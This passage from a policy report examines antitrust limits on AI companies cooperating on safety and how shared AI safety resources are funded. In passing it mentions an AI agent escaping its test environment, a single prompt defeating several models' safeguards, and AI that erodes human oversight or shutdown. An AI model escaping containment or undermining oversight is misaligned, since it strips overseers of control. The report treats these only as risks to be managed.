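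A restriction may also escape the per se rule if a joint product depends on it. In a 1984 case about college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't hold a contest without agreeing on its rules. The Court still struck down the colleges' limits on televised games as too restrictive. By analogy, two AI companies that test a new model together could probably defend a promise not to release it until the test is finished. A general promise to slow down would be much harder to defend.

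### A test tool, an incident report and a delayed release

Sharing a test tool carries the least legal risk of these three kinds of cooperation. Two companies might together write a program that checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Each then runs it on its own models and decides for itself what to do about the results. Neither learns the other's prices or launch dates, so they compete as before. The risk grows if they deny the tool to a smaller rival to keep that rival out of the market, or if they agree not to sell any model that fails the test.

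In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. They may also not have wanted a competitor to see their next product.

Exchanging incident reports is riskier, and the risk depends on what the reports contain. The sentence "Our agent escaped its test environment through a flaw in this software" helps a rival fix the same flaw. If the report adds "Our next model for banks will be six weeks late because of this flaw," the rival also learns how long it can keep its prices up. Companies can reduce the risk by having a neutral body remove commercial details and by limiting the reports to safety staff. A court would normally apply the rule of reason to such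 an exchange. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that most safety collaborations would probably be lawful under it.

An agreement to delay a release is the riskiest of the three because it directly limits what customers can buy. Suppose two companies have ten million subscribers between them, each paying $20 a month, and competition between their new models would have cut the price to $15. A three-month delay would then cost the subscribers $150 million, and a court could award them three times that, or $450 million. The subscribers would lose the same amount whether the companies feared a cyberattack or wanted to protect their profits.

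The risk also depends on how the companies arrange the delay. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed four versions of a pause that would begin when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and Felstead (2025) applies antitrust law to each. If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court could well find it illegal per se. If each company instead signs a contract with the same outside auditor, promising to stop when any company's model fails a test, a court might be persuaded to apply the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

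### What MLCommons files with the government

American consortia can reduce their legal risk under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 to encourage joint research and later extended to joint production. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a consortium may notify the DOJ and the FTC who its members are and what they plan to do. The government publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, its official journal.

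MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, first filed on 15 September 2020 and has since reported changes in its membership. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025) describes an update from 5 August 2025, less than three months after the previous one. MLCommons had gained 23 members, 15 of them individuals and the rest organisations such as the University of Florida, and one company had left. Its planned work had not changed.

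The Act requires courts to judge a consortium's joint research under the rule of reason, whether or not the consortium has filed. If it has filed, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, for conduct that the filing covers. For a loss of $10 million, that means $10 million in damages instead of $30 million. A court can also make a plaintiff who brings a frivolous case pay the consortium's legal fees. Filing does not mean the government has approved the conduct. Customers can still sue, and the government can still ask a court to stop it.

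The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, but not dividing up a market, restricting how members sell their products, or exchanging prices, costs and sales figures that the research does not require. MLCommons' members can therefore write test prompts together, but the Act would not protect them if they agreed to stop selling every model that earned a "Poor" grade, because each company has to make that decision itself.

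### Why a filing does not help with an urgent call

Suppose a researcher discovers that one prompt defeats the safeguards of three companies' models, including her employer's, and wants to call her counterparts at the other two. The Act's rule-of-reason protection applies to people who are "making or performing a contract" for a joint venture, and she has no contract with them. Her company's lawyers would have to consider what she plans to disclose and how the others might use it. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers don't find the law clear enough to let researchers make such calls freely.

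The companies could also ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department expects to challenge a plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either can take months, which is acceptable for a new consortium but too slow when companies must decide within hours.

A standing agreement would solve part of the problem. The companies could name their contacts in advance, define what they may discuss and file the agreement once. The researcher's call would then be part of carrying out a contract. But the agreement would help only companies that had already signed it, and it might not cover what they decide to do next. If all three agreed to close a suspicious customer's account, they would be restricting the sale of a service, and the Act excludes such restrictions.

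### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The best-known standing arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to it. The forum supports outside research through an AI Safety Fund. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. Felstead (2025) found very few public details about how this works, so outsiders can't judge how much the members tell one another.

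The forum's clearest complaint about antitrust law concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Someone copying American models this way might open a hundred accounts at each of three companies. Each company sees only its own hundred accounts, which may look like those of ordinary customers. If the companies compared network addresses and patterns of use, they could recognise that the accounts were part of a single campaign.

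According to Just Security, the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The distinction makes legal sense because recognising a suspicious account requires only information, while jointly refusing to serve its owner could look like a boycott.

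### The missing American guidelines

Companies used to have general guidelines on working with competitors, which the DOJ and the FTC published in 2000. These explained how the agencies would assess joint projects but did not bind the courts. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered competitors with no more than 20 percent of the market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead (2025) doubts that these zones would help the leading AI companies, which are too large and too few. The guidelines' general method was more useful to them, because the agencies applied the rule of reason to restrictions that a beneficial joint project reasonably needed.

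The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without a replacement ready, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect changes in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

On 23 February 2026 the DOJ and FTC asked the public what new guidelines should contain. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) lists information and data sharing among the topics they raised. Several research organisations, including RAND, asked the agencies to address AI security. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to *The Prompt* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group. In mid-November, antitrust experts consulted by the Chamber were still calling for guidance on AI safety. The agencies appear to have published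 no replacement guidelines by early December 2026.

Even good guidelines would not fully protect companies, because a private plaintiff can sue over conduct that the agencies accept. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes a September lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The companies have to defend themselves even if the accusation is unfounded.

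### The 2026 collaboration bill

A bipartisan bill would close this gap for some kinds of cooperation. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it on 23 July 2026, together with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create an antitrust exemption for work on six kinds of risk:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, develops or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
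2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
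6. Someone gains unauthorised access to AI that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill leaves out many harms that shared safety tools deal with, such as child abuse, defamation and self-harm. Companies that work together to address those harms would still have to rely on existing law.

The bill would let companies exchange information and help one another with software, staff or data to address the six listed risks. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, though other purposes could account for an insubstantial part of what they did. A company that receives information would also need internal controls on how its staff use it.

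Companies could also agree to delay a model or limit its release, provided they first sent the DOJ a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not have to wait for a reply. The DOJ could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Higher prices alone would not be grounds for stopping them.

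These terms are too loose in some ways. The bill sets no time limit on a delay. The notice would stay secret, whereas anyone can read MLCommons' filings in the *Federal Register*. The sponsors' summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), says price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal. But the clause in the bill that rules these out applies only to sharing information and assistance. If two companies agreed to "limit" their models so that one served only banks and the other only hospitals, the outcome would depend on whether they could prove safety was their exclusive purpose.

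That requirement could also make the bill less useful to honest companies. A developer whose model is behind schedule gains commercially when its rivals wait. Even if it sincerely believes the danger is real, it may struggle to prove that profit played almost no part in its decision, so its lawyers might advise against signing.

The bill had made little progress by December. The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), and there is no sign that either chamber has voted on it. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators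 sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but there is no sign that the exemption became law.

### Europe's exemption for joint research

The EU treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research agreements in advance, so companies don't have to justify each one or file anything. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25 percent when they sign. Everyone who takes part must have full access to the final results. The companies lose the exemption if they fix prices, and generally if they limit output or sales.

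The regulation reflects the view that joint research works best when the partners bring different skills or assets. A small AI developer and a biology company testing a model together would fit this description well. The Frontier Model Forum's six members would probably exceed the market-share limit. Exceeding it would not make their research illegal, but they would have to show that its benefits outweighed any harm to competition.

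The table compares the three proposals under each set of rules.

| Proposal | Risk in the US today | US research Act | 2026 bill, if it passed | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a test tool | Low | Covers joint development under a contract | Covers tools for the six listed risks | Covers joint development within the market-share limit |
| Exchanging incident reports | Moderate | Covers reports that a joint project needs | Covers reports about the six listed risks | Covers only exchanges that joint research needs |
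| Agreeing to delay a release | High | Does not cover it | Covers it after notice to the DOJ | Does not cover it |

### The fear of a safety cartel

Companies have used technical cooperation to avoid competing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three companies made the agreement at technical meetings about exhaust cleaning, which had a legitimate purpose. They did not fix car prices, but drivers and everyone who breathed the exhaust lost the benefit of better technology.

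An agreement among AI companies to slow down could do similar harm. The leading companies would keep selling their existing models without having to outspend one another on new ones. They might also agree on safety requirements that a start-up could not afford. In September 2026, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. The week before, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

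Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and feared that if safety could excuse harm to competition, companies would soon ask courts to accept other social goals as excuses.

Supporters of the bill reply that it is much narrower than a general permission to slow down, and that a similar law already exists. In April 2014 the DOJ and the FTC said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies still had doubts, so Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. Just Security argues that this law made the rules much clearer, but gives no figures on whether companies shared more. The law covers information and assistance, so it is a good precedent for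 exchanging incident reports but not for delaying releases. It has also needed renewal, and Cybersecurity Dive, a news site, reports that Congress extended it in February 2026 only until the end of September.

### Would the companies cooperate anyway?

Some critics doubt that antitrust law is what stops the companies from working together on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Much of the evidence on the other side comes from interested parties. The forum represents companies that would benefit, Google supports the bill, and Just Security's article is by people who run an institute that advised the bill's sponsors. The article acknowledges that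 commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

Distillation can help show whether rivalry or fear of competition law keeps AI companies from sharing information. All the leading American companies lose money when someone copies their models, so they have a strong commercial reason to work together to stop it. If they still avoid discussing how, fear of the law is a more plausible explanation than rivalry. By contrast, a company that reports an accident embarrasses itself and saves its competitors from the same mistake, so it might stay silent even if the law clearly allowed it to speak. An exemption would therefore probably increase cooperation against distillation more than it would increase candour about accidents.

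The companies could make their case more convincing by asking the DOJ for a business review letter on a specific plan, such as a shared format for incident reports with no prices, customers or launch dates. If the DOJ refused or took a year to answer, they would have good evidence of a legal obstacle. If it approved the plan and they still didn't share anything, Congress would have less reason to believe them.

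Protecting the sharing of tools and incident reports seems worthwhile even if some companies have exaggerated their fears, because it does little harm to competition and a safe harbour can exclude commercial information. Coordinated delays need stricter conditions than the bill contains. Each delay could expire after 60 days unless the DOJ approved an extension, and the DOJ could publish a summary once the danger had passed. The DOJ should also be able to ask a court to end a delay if the harm to customers clearly exceeds the reduction in risk. Legislation is a better way to impose a longer pause, because it would bind companies that refused to sign and would not require competitors to negotiate when to compete.

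## Who pays for shared AI resources?

American law lets rival companies build a safety tool together, but someone still has to pay for it. Suppose a shared testing tool costs $6 million a year and saves each of 20 AI firms $1 million a year, because none has to build its own. If they split the cost equally, each pays $300,000 a year and comes out $700,000 ahead.

One firm then stops paying but keeps using the tool. It gains the full $1 million, while the other 19 each pay about $16,000 more. They still save much more than they pay, so they may carry on. But every firm has the same reason to stop paying, and dues rise each time one does. Once only six firms are paying, each spends $1 million to save $1 million. If one more stops, the other five would have to pay $1.2 million each, so they close the tool and all 20 firms lose their savings. Free-riding means benefiting from a shared resource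 without contributing to its cost, and here it ends a tool that could save the firms more than three times what it costs.

Something similar happened to OpenSSL, free software that encrypts internet traffic. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* cites it as one of the open-source tools that transformed computer security. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, but by 2014 the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. That April, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords from servers' memory. Within weeks, about a dozen large companies that had already depended on OpenSSL promised at least $100,000 a year each for three years to support it and similar projects.

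### A pledge that firms can get back

Firms can reduce free-riding with a refundable pledge, which economists call an assurance contract. In the example, 12 of the 20 firms each pledge $500,000, for a total of $6 million. The tool is funded only if all 12 pay. Otherwise, nobody gets it and the firms that paid get their money back. The table shows what one of the 12 gains in each case.

| | The other 11 pay | At least one of the other 11 does not |
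|---|---|---|
| This firm pays | $500,000 (saves $1 million, pays $500,000) | Nothing (it gets a refund) |
| This firm does not pay | Nothing (there is no tool) | Nothing |

For each firm, paying is never worse than refusing, and it is better whenever the other 11 firms pay. Under ordinary dues, a firm could refuse to pay and still get the tool, but here its refusal would end the project. The refund also means that a firm doesn't risk paying for a tool that is never built.

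The pledge does not make the other eight firms contribute. Once the 12 have paid, the tool will exist whether or not the eight contribute, so each of the eight can save $1 million without paying, twice what a paying firm gains after its contribution. The 12 could exclude them, but the tool would then no longer be free for everyone, including universities and small companies that could never have paid $500,000.

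All 20 firms would therefore prefer to be among the eight, and the drive may stall while each waits for others to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested paying signers a small bonus if a drive falls short. A firm that expects the drive to fail then gains by signing, which makes failure less likely, but someone has to fund the bonus. Renewal is harder because the tool costs $6 million every year, and once firms rely on it, they are less likely to believe a threat to close it because they expect somebody to step in.

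### Where the money comes from

Most shared resources rely on one or more of five sources.

| Source | How steady it is | Who gains influence | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Steady until the grant ends, often after a few years | Donors, who choose the projects | Projects with no contacts among donors |
| Membership dues | Steady while members find the resource useful | Members, especially if votes depend on dues | People who cannot pay, unless the fee is waived |
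| Government grants | Can last a decade, but budgets and ministers change | Officials, who set the priorities | Work that does not fit those priorities |
| Paid services on top of free content | Steady while customers need the service | Large customers, mainly over the service itself | Projects with nothing extra to sell |
| Levies on AI companies | Steady once in law, but rise and fall with whatever is taxed | Whoever distributes the proceeds | Groups that the law does not recognise |

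Many projects combine several of these funding sources. Open Data Policy Lab's *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons* compares ten data commons from a collection of more than 60 that support public-interest AI. The largest sum went to All of Us, an American programme that aims to collect health data from a million people. A law gave it $1.5 billion over ten years, starting in 2016. Common Voice relies on grants and donations, and meets its funders every quarter. POSMO, a Swiss cooperative for data about how people travel, started with seed money from a foundation and sells shares to its members.

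Several of the ten let some people pay less. MLCommons waives its membership fees for academics, individuals and small start-ups, and the foundation behind OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, can waive its own for people who actively contribute to the map. INSIGHT, a British collection of 35 million eye images, sets its price based on how applicants want to use the images and the commercial value of that use. A university and a drug company can therefore pay different amounts for the same data.

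The lab describes government-led projects as benefiting from long-term commitments, but the ten-year period in the All of Us law ends in 2026. The comparison also can't show which funding model works best, because the lab chose the ten cases to illustrate a range of funding, relied on what their websites disclosed and did not assess whether the models last. A study of projects that had closed would give better evidence of whether they do.

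### ROOST, Current AI and their donors

Companies and foundations provided the first funding for ROOST, the nonprofit behind the moderation tools Coop and Osprey. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) reports more than $27 million for the first four years. ROOST's president put the figure at $28 million in a letter at the launch (François, in *Launching ROOST*), and about three months later ROOST reported $28.5 million in "funding and in-kind contributions". The totals may differ because of rounding or new gifts, or because the higher ones include donated staff time and software. Each total comes to about $7 million a year, close to the cost of the tool in the example.

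The companies had a good reason to contribute. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned other platforms' content for abuse, and cut off Smyte's customers half an hour after announcing the purchase. Discord, one of those customers, had to build its own system. Clint Smith, its chief legal officer, told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and others had already built what Discord needed, but only for themselves. Smith chaired ROOST's board when it launched, so an executive of one funder had influence from the start. The partners also agreed to use the tools and contribute code. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not partners, but Meta contributed indirectly, because Coop connects to free software that Meta had published.

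The savings from a shared tool vary far more than in the example. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes a small messaging platform that runs Coop for $260 a month, 60 percent less than the alternatives. That implies a saving of less than $5,000 a year, so Kyodo would have no financial reason to pay dues of $300,000. An organisation with tens of millions of users told ROOST that Coop had cut its safety team's costs by about 95 percent. These are ROOST's own success stories, but they suggest that it should ask its biggest users for money and not charge the small ones.

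The nonprofit ROOST may not know who all of Coop's users are. Its *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) thanks people who run the software without having told anyone, and says a public good is supposed to work that way. Another copy costs ROOST nothing, so it has no reason to object. But ROOST can't easily ask unknown users for money, and its launch funding was meant to last only until about early 2029.

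Current AI started at the same Paris summit in February 2025 with a much larger sum. The French government, foundations and companies including Google pledged $400 million, and the organisation hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The pledges were 16 percent of that goal, or $80 million a year if spread over the five years.

Programmers can't be paid from a pledge until the donor transfers the money and Current AI passes it on. A fund could attract $400 million in pledges, receive $150 million and spend $40 million in its first two years without any donor breaking a promise. Current AI's launch figure shows only the amount pledged. Its first chatbot, which contributors built on Apertus in seven weeks, is unlikely to have used more than a small part of that amount. If Current AI regularly published how much had been pledged, received and spent, project teams would know how much they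 could count on.

### What a government fund can pay for

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays programmers to maintain and secure open-source software that many others depend on. It has supported projects including OpenBLAS, a library for matrix calculations used in scientific and machine-learning software. According to heise online's *Budget 2025*, the German parliament's budget committee raised the planned 2025 budget of the agency's main programme, the Sovereign Tech Fund, from €15 million to about €18.4 million, within a total of almost €29 million. The fund's share would pay to maintain only about three tools as expensive as the one in the example.

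The parties that voted for the increase were governing in a coalition that collapsed in November 2024, before parliament had passed the budget. Menhard (2026) reports in *Kein Moos für Open Source* that experts see little money for open source in the draft 2027 budget, despite the promises in the new government's coalition agreement.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila call the German agency "small, palliative" but want other countries to copy and expand it. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) asks for a European version with at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year. *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*, a blog post on dri.es, puts the EU's plans for open source as a whole at €2 billion over seven years and compares this with the €264 billion a year that Europe spends mostly on American software and services. Each year, the plan amounts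 to about 0.1 percent of that spending. The comparison doesn't show how much money is needed, since most of the €264 billion buys finished products and support.

A 2021 study for the European Commission found that each euro of public spending on open source returns four to five euros to the European economy, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source*. If that is roughly right, governments have reason to pay even when no single company does, because the gains are spread among so many users. But officials can't use an average across all open source to decide whether to fund a particular dataset or safety test.

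### Building a resource and keeping it alive

Funders often find it easier to pay for new resources than for maintenance. Suppose a speech dataset costs $2 million to create and $400,000 a year to host, correct and update. After five years, maintenance has cost as much as creation. At a 4 percent annual yield, covering maintenance permanently would require a $10 million endowment, five times the cost of creating the dataset.

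Coop shows that even an existing product can need a lot of work before others can use it. It began as Cove, a service that a start-up ran for its customers. Philanthropic donors paid for ROOST to acquire the technology in July 2025, but other organisations could not yet run it on their own servers. ROOST, which describes acquiring the code as "the easy part", spent months rebuilding it and released the first version in February 2026.

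European funding has had the same bias towards new work. The European Commission reports that its Next Generation Internet programme has provided about €190 million to more than 1,700 projects since 2018, an average of around €110,000 each. That is enough to employ one or two programmers for a year. The programme helped many small teams develop projects, but *The EU Open Source Strategy*, also from the Commission, lists limited long-term funding and difficulty in maintaining projects among the remaining problems. The Commission plans an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to help.

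The best evidence on abandonment comes from ordinary software. In 2019 a team led by Guilherme Avelino examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub and found that the main developers had abandoned 315 of them, or 16 percent. New developers rescued 128 of these. The other 187, about a tenth of the sample, were not rescued, and less popular projects may do worse. Most of the rescuers took over because they used the software themselves. They struggled to find time and to get permission to change the official version. AI coding agents have probably made the work quicker since then, but somebody still has to review the changes and have the authority to publish them. A project can easily solve the permission problem by naming a successor in advance.

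The Open Source Initiative (OSI) warns that components without maintenance funding may become less secure or lose their maintainers. Software Heritage (2026), an archive of source code, announced that it would systematically preserve projects supported by the Sovereign Tech Fund, because critical code can disappear when a hosting site closes. An archive lets people recover the code, but it doesn't fix bugs. Datasets can also go unmaintained. The Stack went years without an update, and no lasting body could handle complaints about ROOTS after BigScience ended.

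### Wikipedia's crawlers and its paying customers

Heavy use can also raise maintenance costs, as crawlers have done at the Wikimedia Foundation. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, close to readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from a main data centre and cost more to send, so bots caused most of the foundation's most expensive traffic in 2025, although they accounted for only about 35 percent of page views.

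AI companies can also affect the Wikimedia Foundation's income. Wikipedia raises much of its money by showing appeals to readers, and people who get an answer from a chatbot don't see them. In October 2025 the foundation reported that human page views had fallen about 8 percent in a year, which it attributed partly to AI. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) had warned that people might stop visiting the sites that supplied a model's training data, and then stop contributing to them.

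In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation started Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells large users a fast, reliable and promptly updated feed of articles that anyone can read and copy for free. In the year to June 2024 the service brought in about $3.4 million, slightly more than the foundation spent on internet hosting. But the foundation's total revenue was about $185 million, and it spent over $100 million on salaries. Income from the service has probably grown since, because in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among the service's customers.

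This model is attractive because it raises money from heavy users while keeping the articles open to everyone, and it gives those customers no say over the articles' content. The Open Data Policy Lab similarly recommends charging for services such as analysis and technical support while keeping basic access free. But the model works best for resources that change constantly, since an AI company that has downloaded a finished collection of old books has little reason to pay for a feed. Even Wikipedia can't make companies subscribe, so they can still crawl the articles without paying and leave the foundation to cover the cost.

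### The case for a levy

A levy would make free-riding much harder because companies that train on shared text or depend on shared software would have to pay according to a rule. Hardin's herdsmen might agree to tax themselves in the same way. Huang and Siddarth suggest that a consortium that monitors AI and sets standards could be funded in a similar order, starting with voluntary membership and considering public money or a tax if that failed.

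Chandrasekhar and Ávila also give a moral reason. They argue that AI companies take openly licensed content and volunteers' software for free, while the communities and libraries behind them struggle for money. They point to proposals for an AI tax or levy to support cultural and knowledge institutions and teach people about AI. If AI companies earned $100 billion a year in a country, a levy of only 0.1 percent would raise $100 million, several times the Sovereign Tech Fund's budget.

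Deciding who should pay is harder. Suppose one company trains a model and gives away the weights, and another earns $500 million a year from a service built on it. A levy on training would charge the first company and discourage it from sharing again, while a levy on services would charge the company earning the money, which may have trained nothing. Huang and Siddarth also ask whether a tax could depend on the number of data points a model uses, and how to count them. A carefully edited encyclopaedia article and a page of spam could each count as one. Revenue is easier to measure, though a company that adds AI to its search engine or office software could dispute how much of its income comes from AI.

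American telephone companies have paid a levy of this kind for decades. They contribute a share of their interstate and international revenue to the Universal Service Fund, which spends around $8 billion a year on connections for rural areas, schools, libraries and people on low incomes. The rate rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to about 36 percent in 2025 because customers moved to internet services that the levy did not cover. An AI levy would need a broad definition of revenue to avoid the same problem. Telephone companies usually pass the levy on to their customers, so users might also end up paying much of an AI levy.

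A government acting alone could also face legal challenges. Huang and Siddarth cite Maryland's tax on digital advertising, which opponents argued interfered with commerce between states and conflicted with a federal law on internet taxes. Countries whose taxes fall mostly on American companies may face pressure from the US government.

### Who would receive the money?

Paying everyone whose writing helped train a model would achieve little. If a country divided $100 million among 50 million people, each would get $2, and finding each person could cost more than that. Huang and Siddarth argue that paying individuals for data would also reward those who spend the most time online. The same $100 million could give 200 teams $500,000 each to maintain datasets, tools and archives.

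The money might not reach such teams unless the law required it. An earlier Californian proposal for a "data dividend" would have spent the proceeds on things like education rather than on maintaining datasets. A levy would also tend to raise money where AI companies have the most customers. The Kenyan speakers who recorded the Dholuo dataset would get nothing from a European levy unless the law allowed payments abroad. An independent board with members from several kinds of project could distribute the money, but any board would find it easier to fund established institutions than a loose group of volunteers.

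Governments could fund some of this without a new tax. Chandrasekhar and Ávila suggest gradually redirecting money that governments already pay to the dominant AI companies. A government that spends $500 million a year on AI services could set aside 1 percent of it, or $5 million, for the shared resources on which those services depend. This is easier to introduce than a tax, but companies that don't sell to the government would contribute nothing.

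### Would a levy license extraction?

A levy could worsen the "commonswashing" that Chandrasekhar and Ávila warn about if AI companies treated paying it as permission to take whatever they wanted for their closed products. For example, a community that had refused to share recordings of its elders might be told that the companies had already paid the levy.

An AI levy could take away copyright owners' right to refuse the use of their work, depending on the kind of levy. Many European countries allow people to copy music for private use and charge makers or importers of recording devices a fee, which goes to musicians and other copyright owners. The owners get money but can't forbid the copying. An AI levy on that model would replace the right to refuse with a payment. Paying an ordinary tax, however, doesn't give a company permission to use anyone's work. A law could state that the AI levy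 leaves opt-outs, licences and privacy rights unchanged.

A levy on AI revenue could make recipients more cautious about opposing AI companies. A library that gets half its budget from the levy loses income when those companies earn less, so its managers may hesitate to block a crawler or support a lawsuit. Dominant funders often create this problem, but a levy is less dangerous than a voluntary gift because an offended company can't cancel its share. Recipients could limit the risk by spending the levy on repairs and equipment and paying their permanent staff from other income.
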